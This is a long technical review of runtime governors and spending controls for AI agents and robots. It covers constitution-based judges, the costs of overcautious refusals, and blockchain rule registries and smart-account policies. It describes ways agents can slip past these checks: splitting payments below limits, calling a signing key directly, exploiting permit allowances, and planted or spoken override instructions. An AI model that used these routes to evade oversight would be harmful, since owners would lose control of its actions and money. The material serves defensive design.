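The revisions gave the Superego general instructions in plain English, such as to assume that users are allowed to use any account they have access to, and not to treat every automated message as spam. These few sentences removed nearly all the unnecessary refusals. But Watson and colleagues revised the constitution after seeing the AgentHarm results and then tested it on AgentHarm again, so the final figures are probably better than the system would achieve on new tasks.

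The labels are also debatable. The team examined 19 refusals of tasks labeled harmless and judged 11 appropriate, including the refusal of a task that looked like gift card fraud. Five others were clear mistakes.

The final version let through six of 176 harmful tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to search a clinic's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and to confirm the prescriptions that had been paid for. The Superego misclassified this as fraud prevention and apparently had no information that the agent could send emails. Better context might have prevented the mistake, as it would for a governor with fixed rules.

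A judge like this can also be inconsistent. In a test, the team hid an instruction in a constitution that made the agent write a poem about trees instead of answering. The Superego accepted the instruction at first but began to refuse it after repeated attempts, although nobody had changed the rule. Watson and colleagues consider this "intuitive suspicion" promising. It is also a reason for caution, because an owner learns less from testing a governor whose answers can change while the rules stay the same.

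The benchmarks measured harm and refusals but not delay. A second model has to read each plan before the agent can act, which takes far longer than AgentSpec's few milliseconds. Watson and colleagues warn that extra layers can greatly increase cost and delay.

### Shared blind spots

If the judge and the agent are the same model, the judge may miss the mistakes that the agent makes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together when one hands its work to the other. They ran 18,000 missions and scored them with fixed rules rather than a model. When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no significant difference.

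If a governor used two judges that each missed 10% of violations, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1% of violations. If their mistakes overlapped as much as the Mistral agents' failures did, both would miss about 9.5%, and the second judge would add very little. The experiment didn't test judges, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they are a good reason to choose a different model for the judge, or to use fixed rules wherever possible.

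Fixed rules and model judges complement each other. A rule can guarantee that no transfer above 100 dollars goes out without review, and a model can flag a smaller one that looks like fraud. If the strictest verdict applies, as in AgentBound, a model's mistake can't override the rule.

### A classifier for a robot arm

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combine a small language model with a fixed threshold. ("Neuro-symbolic" means that a system joins a trained neural network to explicit rules.) The model reads a text description of a robot arm's next task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

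R = 0.6 · p(unsafe) + 0.2 · (1 − highest probability) + 0.2 · variance

Here the highest probability and the variance refer to the model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". If R reaches the threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

The second term is supposed to make the governor more cautious when the model is unsure. But the variance goes up as the model becomes more certain, so the last two terms largely cancel. With two possible answers, together they always add between 0.05 and 0.1. The score is therefore little more than the predicted probability of harm on a different scale.

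The classifier was about 73% accurate. It missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe cases (33%) and raised a false alarm in 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). Its errors on new examples also grew during training, a sign that it was memorising the training data. Those data came from ETHICS, a set of short descriptions of everyday moral situations, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the governor would work on robot arms. The governor also scores only a description of the action, not the scene, so "hand over the knife" gets the same score whether an adult or a toddler is reaching for it. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present the governor as an addition to ordinary physical safety controls, and these results could not support a stronger claim. They say that it runs in real time without much loss of efficiency, but give no measurements of either.

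### When every step is allowed

The checks described so far each cover one action. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above 100 dollars, and it owes a supplier 760 dollars. The agent makes eight payments of 95 dollars. A governor that checks each payment separately allows all eight. The agent may have learned that smaller payments go through, without trying to cheat.

The remedy is a limit on the running total, like the invoice agent's daily cap. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the payments and L is the limit, the governor allows payment number t only if

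a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ ≤ L

A limit of 100 dollars a day blocks the second payment, which would bring the total to 190. But if the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay 95 dollars at 11:59 p.m. and another 95 two minutes later. A limit over any 24-hour period prevents this.

Mechanical conscience, the filter by Batzorig and colleagues that makes small corrections to a machine's actions, includes a score for a whole course of action. They call it mechanical guilt:

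G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀDₜ, with t = T in the last term

D is the size of the violation at each step, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The score works well for revealing many small breaches, such as when a robot keeps passing slightly too close to people.

It solves the payment problem only if the designer defines D as the amount by which the running total exceeds 100 dollars. D is then 0 for the first payment, 90 for the second and 185 for the third, so the governor can step in at the second. If D instead measures how far each payment exceeds 100 dollars, it is zero for all eight, and so is their sum.

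Discounting can also hide late violations. With γ = 0.9, a breach at step 50 counts about 0.5% as much as the same breach at the start. Discounting makes sense for planning, where distant predictions are uncertain, but a record of what an agent has already done should normally use γ = 1.

Totals can't capture every dangerous sequence. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to email people outside the company, but not to do one after the other. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a system called ContrAgent that checks the whole series of tool calls against formulas in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "after". The rule about customer records could take this form, with G for "from now on":

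G(read_records → G ¬email_outsider)

Once the agent has read the records, the rule bars it from emailing an outsider for the rest of the session. This also blocks a harmless email to Dana, so rules about sequences can prevent more useful work than rules about single actions.

A governor needs a memory to apply any of these rules. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the evaluator for their contracts as stateless, meaning it can judge each turn without the earlier ones. It could enforce a daily limit only if the current state already included the day's total. AgentSpec's conditions can use the agent's history, although the published examples use only the current action or situation. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes another framework, "Policies on Paths", whose rules mainly govern the agent's whole path. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) likewise grades a complete series of steps,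 including the final answer. Such a grade helps test an agent before release, but it comes too late to stop the second payment.

The memory also has to match what has actually happened. If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, the memory may not show whether the money left. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lets a contract record an upper bound on spending instead of the exact amount. The governor can then count the uncertain payment as spent, which may delay a later invoice but keeps spending within the limit.

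Agents can also divide a task among other agents. If an agent with a 100-dollar budget gives that same budget to each of three helpers, they can spend 300 dollars in total. *Agent Contracts* (2026) prevents this with conservation laws, which keep the total an agent hands out within its own budget. The framework can't yet stop a model in the middle of a response, because that would require support from model providers.

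Even agents that all follow their own rules can cause trouble together. Batzorig and colleagues simulated four agents moving to different goals in a shared space and counted how often any two came too close:

| Check | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent separately | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Each agent and each pair | 3.1% | 92.2% |
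| Agents, pairs and the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Checking the agents separately hardly helped, because no agent was doing anything wrong by itself. Checking pairs of agents removed most of the near-collisions but lowered the task completion rate by about four percentage points. The simulation was very simple, ran for 200 episodes, and didn't include a comparison with the best existing methods for keeping several agents safe.

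### What a 99% success rate means

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are violations. A governor catches 99% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. On an average day, this happens:

| | Violations | Harmless actions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| Let through | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

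Only 9.9 of the 109.8 blocked actions (9%) are violations. The governor blocks about ten harmless actions for each violation it blocks because harmless actions are so much more common. It still lets through one violation every ten days, or about 37 a year.

A person who spends three minutes reviewing each blocked action will need five and a half hours a day. After approving hundreds of harmless actions, the reviewer may start to approve blocked actions without looking closely. If the reviewer approves 5% of the real violations, about 0.5 get through each day, five times as many as the governor misses. Reducing false alarms would therefore do more for safety than raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9%. If the governor wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless actions, the reviewer would have about 20 cases a day, and half of them would be real violations.

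With the robot-arm classifier's error rates, the same company would miss about three of the ten violations and block more than 2,100 harmless actions every day.

The 99% governor blocks about ten harmless actions for every violation it stops, so it is worth having if a violation does more than ten times as much damage as an unnecessary block. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* argues that the two kinds of error are fundamentally different because a person can reverse a wrongful block, but no one can undo a data theft or a settled fraud. This is usually true of payments and emails, but less so when the delay itself does harm, as when an agent can't pay for an urgent repair or order a medicine in time.

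The harm done by false alarms also depends on what happens after a block. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that checks every output against a sealed policy and shuts the agent down if a check fails. In controlled trials, Aegis took a median of 238 milliseconds to verify a proof of compliance and added about 9 milliseconds to publishing an output. Those delays are tolerable for most office work. But if its checks had the error rates in the table, Aegis would shut the agent down about once every 90 actions, nearly always because of a false alarm. Shutting the agent down makes sense only where false alarms are extremely rare or a single violation would be catastrophic.

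The calculation also assumes that violations are ordinary mistakes. Someone deliberately trying to get a harmful action through can make repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a person who learns from each refusal may do better. The governor should therefore pause an agent after a few refusals. A spending limit in the account itself also helps, because it still applies when the governor wrongly approves a payment.

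## Rules stored as text on a blockchain

Some projects publish an agent's rules on a blockchain in plain English, without code to enforce them. Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7777*, propose a standard way to do this for robots on Ethereum. Most of them work at OpenMind, which makes software for robots. ERC is short for Ethereum Request for Comment, a type of standard for applications built on Ethereum. The proposal began as a draft in September 2024 and had reached the "Review" stage by December 2025. According to the blockchain training provider Cyfrin, it must still pass a final review period before becoming a standard.

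Liphardt and colleagues point out that a robot has no birthplace, so it is unclear which country's rules apply to it, and it can't get a passport or use an ordinary bank. They want humans and robots to form communities by choosing which set of rules to follow.

### An identity and a charter

ERC-7777 consists mainly of two interfaces. An interface is a list of functions that a smart contract must offer so that other programs know how to call it.

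- `IUniversalIdentity` is for a contract that represents one robot. It holds the robot's manufacturer, operator, model and serial number, a public key, and the rules that the robot has agreed to follow.
- `IUniversalCharter` is for a contract that represents a community. It holds the community's rule sets and a list of its members.

The private key that matches the public key should be stored in a secure chip in the robot. To check whether a machine is the one it appears to be, anyone can send it a random number to sign, but a valid signature shows only that the machine has the key.

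The standard's own example of a rule is "A robot must keep a 1m distance from humans." In the sample code that accompanies the standard, a robot registers under this rule as follows:

1. The charter's owner publishes the sentence as a rule set, and the charter stores it as version 1.
2. The robot's owner adds the same sentence to the robot's identity contract.
3. The identity contract asks the charter for membership under version 1.
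4. For each rule in version 1, the charter calls a function in the identity contract named `checkCompliance`.
5. If every call returns "true", the charter lists the robot as a member under version 1.

Both contracts treat the sentence as a string of bytes, so the two copies have to match exactly. If the robot's owner typed "1 m" with a space, the registration would fail.

### What the compliance check checks

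Liphardt and colleagues explain that `checkCompliance` ensures that a robot is adhering to its rules. This is the whole function in the sample code on Ethereum's standards site:

```
if (!robotRules[rule]) {
    revert RuleNotAgreed(rule);
}
return true;
```

`robotRules` records which rules the owner has added. The function returns "true" if the rule is among them, and otherwise the call fails. The function uses no information about where the robot is or what it has done.

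The identity contract does have a separate record of conduct, `complianceStatus`, which the robot's owner can set to true or false for each rule. But `checkCompliance` never reads it. The charter's own check relies on `checkCompliance` and gives these results:

| Situation | Result of the charter's check |
| --- | --- |
| The robot has the rule and keeps its distance | True |
| The robot has the rule and is standing 20 cm from a child | True |
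| The robot has the rule, and its owner has recorded a violation | True |
| The owner has removed the rule since registering | The call fails |
| The member registered as a human | True |

The feature looks unfinished, because the code defines an error named `RuleNotCompliant` but never uses it. In a forum discussion of the proposal, Liphardt and colleagues wrote that a trusted updater is supposed to check the robot's behaviour off-chain, because on-chain checks can be too complex or expensive, and then record the result in `complianceStatus`. They said the updater is the owner in the example but could be any other trusted party.

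A developer could make the function read the status by changing one line. That would help only if someone other than the owner updated the status, because the owner has a reason to report good behaviour. The updater would also have to know how close the robot came to people, which would make it an oracle and raise the usual problems of trusting one.

The table includes the last row because the charter assumes that humans comply. Each new member declares whether it is a human or a robot, so a robot with an ordinary Ethereum account could register as a human and skip the check. Someone could also write an identity contract whose `checkCompliance` returns "true" for every rule. The sample code includes a function for testing a robot's hardware, but the registration function doesn't call it.

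The sample code also wouldn't compile, because it uses several variables that it never declares. A team that adopts ERC-7777 has to write its own version and could make it much stricter, since the standard requires a compliance check but doesn't specify how it works. Other contracts that follow the standard therefore may not share the sample's flaws.

### Who can change the rules

Only the charter's owner can issue new rule sets. If the owner decides that 1 metre is too close and publishes a 2-metre rule as version 2, existing members stay on version 1. New robots can still join under version 1, because the charter accepts any version it has ever stored. A shop that wants 2 metres would have to look up which version each robot joined under.

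One commenter in the forum pointed out that an owner with this much control is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. Liphardt and colleagues replied that they expect DAOs, organisations whose members vote through smart contracts, to run the charters in practice. The standard leaves that choice to whoever builds the contract.

The robot's owner can back out by removing the rule from the identity contract. The robot then fails the charter's check but stays on its list of members. Leaving the charter requires passing the same check, so the owner would have to add the rule again before the robot could leave. The functions for joining and leaving also don't check who is calling them, so a stranger could remove a robot that still has the rule from the charter.

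The sample code enforces only a record of agreement to the rules. A robot's owner alone can add a rule to its identity contract or remove one, and each change is public. Other contracts could use that record, for example by blocking payments to robots that aren't members. This would give owners a good reason to register their robots, but it wouldn't prevent a registered robot from walking into someone.

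### Asimov's laws in a prompt

OpenMind uses ERC-7777 to give rules to the language models that control its robots. *Asimov Governance*, a page of OpenMind's software documentation, describes a program that fetches the rule text from Ethereum and inserts it into the models' prompts. The text is one paragraph based on Asimov's three laws, which are vague. It also requires the robot to be kind and respectful, and to stay at least 50 cm from humans "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". It doesn't specify who may give that instruction, so a passer-by might be able to.

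This program doesn't need the robot's identity contract. In OpenMind's sample request, the sender's address is all zeros, and the request only reads data, so the blockchain doesn't record it. An investigator could not use the blockchain to find out whether a particular robot had loaded the rules. The request also specifies version 2, so a robot that kept sending it would never receive version 3.

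The robot gets the laws from a server that reads the blockchain for it. The documented procedure is to build the request, send it and extract the text, without checking the answer against a known hash or a second server. A compromised server could therefore send the robot different laws even if the text on the blockchain hasn't changed.

In the sample response, even the charter's master copy has a mistake, with a space and an invisible control character in place of the apostrophe in "doesn't". A language model will probably understand the sentence anyway. But if an owner typed the paragraph correctly into an ERC-7777 identity contract, it wouldn't match the master copy and the robot couldn't register.

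### The robot dog

*A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the system running on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. One model described what the camera saw, and another transcribed speech. About once a second, a program combined their output into a short text. A language model instructed to act like a friendly dog then read this text and the rules from Ethereum, and chose the robot's movements, facial expressions and words.

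The team reports that the model often referred to the rules in its output and that the robot consistently behaved safely. When members of the public held up phones with messages such as "bite me", the robot didn't obey. These observations are encouraging, but the paper has no counts, measured distances, or comparison with a robot whose prompt lacked the rules. The instruction to be a friendly dog might have been enough to make the robot behave safely. Even with such a comparison, we would learn little about the blockchain, because the model would read the same words from a file on the robot.

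Zhong and colleagues write that the rules "strongly influenced, but not deterministically controlled" the robot's actions. They typically ran the model at a temperature of 0.9, which lets it give different answers to the same input.

The paper also describes a failure in which the robot turned towards obstacles after the team gave the model laser scanner readings to help it avoid them. When the team asked why it hadn't avoided a dangerous object 32 cm to its left, the model replied, in character as a dog, that it was trying to smell the object. To solve this, the team added context to the readings, such as that a human 32 cm away looked scared. This changed the robot's behaviour, but a person at 32 cm is already well inside the 50 cm limit.

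A distance rule doesn't need a language model. A governor between the model and the motors could check each laser reading and stop the robot from moving closer than 50 cm. It would also react much faster than the model. In the example in OpenMind's *Configuration*, the robot updates every two seconds, and a person walking at a metre a second covers two metres in that time. The same page recommends handling collision avoidance in low-level control loops that run alongside the language model. The rule about kindness fits better in the prompt, because a laser scanner can't measure kindness.

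### When the rules don't arrive

If the request for the rules fails, OpenMind's function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". OpenMind doesn't document what the robot does next. It probably keeps following a local set of rules, because OpenMind's configuration guide requires every robot to have a `system_governance` field containing the laws it must follow. An owner can also leave out the program that reads the blockchain, which is one of many possible inputs, like a camera or a microphone.

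If the robot falls back on local rules when a request to the blockchain fails, it still has rules, but they are whatever the owner wrote, and the public can't inspect them. A robot that failed closed would stand still until it had received the text from the blockchain.

The robots may well have faced this situation already. OpenMind stored the rules on Holesky, a test network where developers tried out Ethereum software. The Ethereum Foundation's *Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement* (2025), published on 1 September, said the network had reached its planned end. Most of the remaining computers that maintained it would shut down two weeks after a final upgrade, and the foundation advised application developers to use another test network, Sepolia.

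In March 2026, OpenMind's documentation still gave Holesky as the location of the rules, and the company doesn't appear to have published a new location. The infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz wrote that, as of October 2025, OpenMind had no production contracts on Ethereum's main network. OpenMind has also rewritten its software in the language Go and stopped maintaining the Python version, according to its *OM1* project page. The documented program for fetching rules is in Python. It is therefore unclear whether any OpenMind robot now gets its rules from a blockchain.

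Zhong and colleagues called the rules immutable, but a blockchain entry is available only while somebody runs the network, and nobody had promised to run Holesky forever. Ethereum's main network would have been much safer for rules meant to keep robots aligned with humans for a long time.

### Hashes and scores

A newer proposal, Dudás's *ERC-8220*, does include a place for verdicts on what an agent has done. It would store only a link to each policy document and a hash of its contents on the blockchain. Anyone with a copy of the document can check it against the hash, but the hash can't restore the document if every copy is lost. A policy can also be "sealed" so that nobody can edit it. A later policy can replace it, but the old one stays on the record.

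An evaluator then judges an agent against a policy. The contract permanently records the verdict, a link to the evidence, and a score from 0 to 10,000, where 9,700 means 97.00%. A verdict of "suspended" stops the agent only if another system looks up the verdict and acts on it.

A commenter on the proposal objected that a score nobody can change may still mean something only to the evaluator who gave it. Suppose a robot with the 1-metre rule meets 100 people in a ten-hour day and gets too close to three of them, for 12 seconds each. An evaluator who counts people would give it 9,700, while one who counts time would give it 9,990, because the violations lasted 36 seconds out of 36,000. Both scores are accurate, but someone who saw only the numbers might think they belonged to different robots.

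The commenter proposed recording each score with the version of the scoring method and a hash of the inputs, the method and the list of evaluators. Several evaluators could also work independently, and the contract would record the median of their scores. Dudás agreed that ERC-8220 guarantees that nobody can tamper with a score but doesn't guarantee that two scores are comparable. The median would also help with the commenter's concern that companies might generate their own scores, unless all the evaluators relied on the same false data from the robot's owner.

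### What a public record is good for

Public text that nobody can secretly change is useful even if it doesn't control the robot. After an accident, an investigator can find out what a rule required at the time, and the operator can't rewrite it to fit what happened. ERC-7777's sample code keeps every version of the rules and records which one each member joined under. Robots from different manufacturers can refer to the same text, and a shop owner can read it before letting a robot in.

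A project can publish rules this way without claiming that the text enforces itself. M0, a platform for issuing digital dollars, publishes rules for the people and companies that use it. Its *Adopted Guidance v1.50* (2025) has a version number, a hash and a link to the vote that approved it. M0 describes these rules as "outside of the enforceable domain" of its smart contracts. OpenMind could usefully label its 50 cm rule the same way.

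OpenMind's *Architecture* lists "logging for accountability" among the benefits of putting a robot's rules on a blockchain. Besides the text of the rules, an investigator needs to know which rules were in the robot's prompt and what the robot did. The robot could log a hash of the rules each time it makes a decision, together with its sensor readings and movements, and its operator could regularly publish a hash of the log. AgentAudit, a company that offered to implement ERC-8220, already does something similar for AI agents. It groups their audit records into batches and stores a hash of each batch on five blockchains.

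An investigator could use a log like this to show that a robot had the 50 cm rule in its prompt and still came within 20 cm of someone. The published hashes would reveal any later changes to the log, but not a distance reading that was wrong when the robot recorded it.

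## Rules as code in the account an agent spends from

When an agent's funds are in a smart-contract account on Ethereum, the account rejects any payment that the spending policy in its code does not allow. The contract cannot stop a robot from moving.

An ordinary Ethereum account has no place for such a policy. In *EIP-4337*, Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard, now usually called ERC-4337, that lets a contract serve as the account and accept or reject requests. It needs no change to Ethereum's basic protocol. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, concludes that such accounts are becoming the default wallet for agents.

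### A subscription for 10 USDC

Alqithami's simplest example is an agent that pays a streaming service 10 USDC a month. USDC is a dollar-backed token. The customer keeps the account's main key, and the agent gets a session key. When the customer subscribes, the service's app generates the session key, and the customer approves a single transaction that installs a policy module in the account. The module is a contract that records which session key the agent will use and allows a payment only under these conditions:

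- The recipient is the streaming service's address.
- The amount is at most 10 USDC.
- At least 30 days have passed since the last payment.
- The session key has not expired.

On the due date, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a request to transfer 10 USDC to the service and signs it with the session key. ERC-4337 calls this request a UserOperation.
2. The agent sends the request to a bundler, a service that packs such requests into an ordinary Ethereum transaction.
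3. The transaction goes to the EntryPoint, a shared contract, which asks the customer's account to validate the request.
4. The account passes the request to the policy module, which checks the signature and the four conditions.
5. If every check succeeds, the EntryPoint has the account make the transfer. Otherwise no money moves.

Bundlers normally simulate the validation before submitting anything. Ethereum's *ERC-7769* gives them separate standard error codes for a request that failed validation and one that arrived outside its permitted time range, so the agent can tell whether to wait or ask the customer for help. A dishonest bundler can delay the payment by ignoring the request, but it cannot loosen the policy, because the nodes run the check again.

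A module that records a payment too late can approve another that it should have blocked. Ethereum's *ERC-7562*, which sets rules for validation, separates validation from execution, and the EntryPoint validates every request in a batch before executing any. If the module checks the date of the last payment during validation but updates it only during execution, two requests in the same batch could both pass. The module should update the date as soon as it approves a payment, or check the date again just before the transfer.

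### The worst loss

Alqithami puts the worst loss at 10 USDC per interval. Suppose a thief steals the session key on the day of the first payment, the customer never notices, and the key expires 900 days later. The thief can make a payment on day 0, day 30 and so on up to day 870, which is 30 payments:

30 × 10 = 300 USDC

Now suppose the customer gives session keys to three agents. If the module keeps a separate payment date for each key, the worst loss is three times as large, or 900 USDC. If all the keys share one date, it stays at 300. With k keys that have separate records, n possible payments per key and a cap of p per payment, the bound is

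loss ≤ k · n · p

The expiry date matters as much as the cap. A key that expires after 90 days allows only three payments, totalling 30 USDC, but one that never expires could eventually empty the account.

All this money would go to the streaming service, so an outside thief would gain nothing unless they also controlled the service's address. In Alqithami's example, the service itself might run the agent, in which case the policy works much like a limit on a direct debit and mainly protects the customer from being overcharged.

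The bound holds only if the contracts work as intended, the account has no other way to pay (such as a second module with looser rules), and the main key stays secret. Someone with that key can usually remove the module that contains the checks, although Alqithami calls them immutable.

The session key must also be restricted to transferring USDC. Alqithami's four conditions, which are only illustrative, don't specify the token or the function. Contracts count tokens in small whole units, so a limit of 10 USDC is written as 10,000,000. If the account also held wrapped bitcoin, a token with eight decimal places, the same limit would allow a payment of a tenth of a bitcoin.

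Network fees need their own limit. In the example, a separate contract called a paymaster pays them. If the account paid its own fees, a thief with the session key could sign a valid 10 USDC payment with an enormous fee, then act as the bundler and collect the fee.

A compromised agent could also do damage without taking any money. The conditions set a maximum payment but no minimum, so the agent could send the service zero USDC. That would restart the 30-day wait, so the subscription would lapse.

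### Permissions that outlast their deadline

Many agents don't have an account with a policy module. They ask an ordinary wallet to sign each payment, and the wallet compares the payment with what the buyer approved. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a payment can pass this check even when the signature authorizes more than the buyer intended.

In their example, a buyer lets an agent spend up to 25 dollars on coffee from one shop by Friday. The wallet receives a "permit" to sign that names the shop, 25 USDC and a Friday deadline, all of which match the buyer's terms. But a permit creates an allowance, a standing right to take money from the account, and the deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit. Once the permit is on the blockchain, whoever controls the shop's key can move the 25 USDC to any address, even months later.

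You et al. ran this attack on copies of the real contracts. In one case, they submitted a permit for 285.09 USDC immediately, then moved the money to the attacker's address 30 days after the buyer's approval had expired.

One paper proves that, for the kinds of signed payment it studied, a payment can be safe to hand to an untrusted agent only if it meets three requirements. The signed fields or trusted code must fix who receives the money, the total must have a limit, and the transfer itself must be impossible outside the approved period. Ordinary permits fail the first requirement because the holder of the allowance chooses the recipient.

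A policy module can contain the same mistake. The function that grants an allowance takes an address and an amount, as the transfer function does. A module that checks only those two values would let the agent grant the streaming service an allowance of 10 USDC, which the service could then send anywhere. So the module should permit only the transfer function.

Repeating caps can have the same weakness as a daily limit that resets at midnight. If a contract allows a fixed amount per period, an approval allows that full amount in every period it touches. With a cap of 10 USDC per 30-day period, a 30-day approval that starts halfway through a period therefore allows 20 USDC. Alqithami's rule avoids this because it measures the time since the last payment.

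You et al. built a checker called Closure, which works out every transfer a signature would allow and compares the result with the buyer's limits. They tested it on 2,130 generated payments and permissions, of which 1,680 allowed something the buyer had not approved. Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. Of the unsafe ones, 265 passed both a check of the displayed details and a check against a list of approved addresses. Some of these were minor, such as 55 that exceeded a limit by a second or a tiny amount of money.

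The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the same team wrote the checker and most of the attacks. The team also used a standard tool that generates its own attack sequences. The tool found a violation in 49 of 56 sampled unsafe cases, and none in anything that Closure had accepted.

### What the account cannot check

Even a flawless policy module checks only the payment. If the customer cancels the subscription by email and nobody revokes the session key, the next payment still meets all four conditions. If the agent renews a subscription that nobody uses, that payment meets them too.

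An approved recipient can also cheat. The streaming service could take the 10 USDC and then block the customer, and the contract would treat this like an honest sale. One remedy is escrow, in which a contract holds the money until someone confirms delivery. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, describes ERC-8183, a proposed standard that gives this job to an evaluator. It warns that such designs give attackers a new target, because a compromised evaluator can release the money when nothing has been delivered.

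A spending policy does not prevent harms that involve no payment. An agent with a perfectly enforced limit of 10 USDC can still publish the customer's viewing history or send abusive messages.

Whether a rule can go in the account depends mostly on what information it needs:

| Rule | Can the account enforce it? | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay at most 10 USDC at a time | Yes | The payment |
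| Pay only these addresses | Yes | The payment and a stored list |
| Wait 30 days between payments | Yes | The block's time and the last payment date |
| Stop when the owner revokes the key | Yes | The owner's signed instruction |
| Pay at most 10 dollars' worth of ether | Only with an oracle | The exchange rate |
| Pay only after delivery | Only if someone confirms delivery | Evidence from outside the blockchain |
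| Refuse invoices that look odd | No | Judgement about the invoice |

Revocation takes effect only when a block includes the owner's instruction, so a payment in an earlier block still goes through.

Alqithami finds that on-chain policies offer transparency and firm enforcement, while off-chain ones are easier to change and can use more context. In the survey's second example, which needs that context, an agent keeps a portfolio at 50% ether, 25% wrapped bitcoin and 25% USDC, and trades when the shares drift by more than 2%. An off-chain policy engine checks each trade against a list of approved exchanges and a daily limit of 25% of the portfolio's value. The wallet needs two of three key shares to sign. The agent has one and the customer's phone has another, so the agent cannot trade alone.

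The two kinds of policy work well together. An account could let the agent make small payments to approved addresses on its own, and require a second signature from an off-chain governor for anything else. If an attacker took over both the agent and the governor, the account's own cap would still limit the loss, as long as it also applied to payments with both signatures.

### When an agent can go around the policy

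*AESP* (Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol; Wang, 2026) describes a policy engine that runs off-chain, in front of the signing key. Before signing a payment, the engine checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of action, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. If any check fails, the request goes to the owner's phone for review.

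This protection depends on every signing request passing through the policy engine, which Wang calls deployment assumption DA1. The assumption applies the condition of mandatory mediation to a key. Wang states that the guarantee is void if a compromised agent can call the signing function directly.

Suppose a wallet holds 5,000 USDC and its policy engine lets an agent spend 100 a day without the owner's approval. If the agent can reach the signing function, it can send all 5,000 in one payment. The blockchain will accept the payment because the signature is valid and the nodes have no record of the policy. If the account itself enforced the limit, the agent could still spend only 100 a day.

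Hiding the key isn't enough to make DA1 true. In Wang's design for web browsers, the key and the policy engine run together in an isolated process that accepts only requests. The process reads the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign, since a compromised agent could describe a payment of 5,000 as a payment of 5. It won't sign a bare hash, because that would hide what the agent was asking for. The spending record also can't be kept in ordinary browser storage belonging to the agent's own website, because the agent could edit it and reset the day's total to zero.

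The policy can still be too loose when DA1 holds. If an agent has several policies, AESP approves a payment that passes any one of them. An owner might allow payments of up to 100 USDC to one supplier and later add an emergency policy that allows up to 1,000 USDC to anyone. The agent can then send 1,000 USDC to a stranger. In Wang's design, the owner confirms changes that broaden an agent's permissions, but still has to notice how the two policies combine.

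If payments are allowed only from 9 a.m., a compromised agent can prepare requests overnight and spend the day's whole budget within seconds of the opening. The owner can freeze the agent, but this doesn't cancel payments the engine has already signed or allowances already on the blockchain.

Wang has written the software and 208 tests for it. The targets are to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically, to block or send for review at most 5% of legitimate ones, and to add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment. The paper presents these targets as hypotheses and describes how to test them.

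### What companies have deployed

Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, launched its Agentic Wallets in February 2026. Owners can limit how much an agent spends per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The stablecoin company Eco says the wallet checks these limits before a payment reaches the secure enclave, the protected hardware that signs it. The limits are therefore off-chain, and the owner relies on Coinbase to apply them.

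Amazon's AgentCore payments service takes a similar approach. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes how Amazon's infrastructure enforces a maximum amount and an expiry time for each payment session, outside the agent's code. These limits protect the owner from a compromised agent, but not from a mistake or breach at Amazon.

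Other developers put the limits on-chain. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a reference deployment on the XDC Network, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum's software. Its buyer agents use ERC-4337 accounts with session keys, and the accounts enforce a cap on each charge and a rolling cap on the total. The wallet company MetaMask has published contracts that let an account delegate limited powers to an agent, with separate modules to limit amounts, recipients and times. Alqithami also lists companies such as ZeroDev and Alchemy that sell tools for building accounts with on-chain policies, but warns that owners can still set these policies too broadly or leave out a spending limit.

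Agents also need a way to receive and pay bills. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website reply to an agent's request with a price, which the agent pays before repeating the request. When the wallets launched, Coinbase said x402 had handled more than 50 million transactions. Mao and colleagues judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, to be the most mature such protocol in early 2026. The protocol can hold an agent's money in escrow and deduct many small charges from it, so any loss is limited to the deposit.

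These protocols don't necessarily check the buyer's limits. An x402 payment usually goes through a facilitator, a service that verifies the payment for the merchant by comparing it with the merchant's request. You et al. tested this check on 780 unsafe payments. When the merchant controlled the request, the check accepted 690 of them, because the payments matched the merchant's dishonest requests. The buyer's wallet or account therefore has to enforce the buyer's limits.

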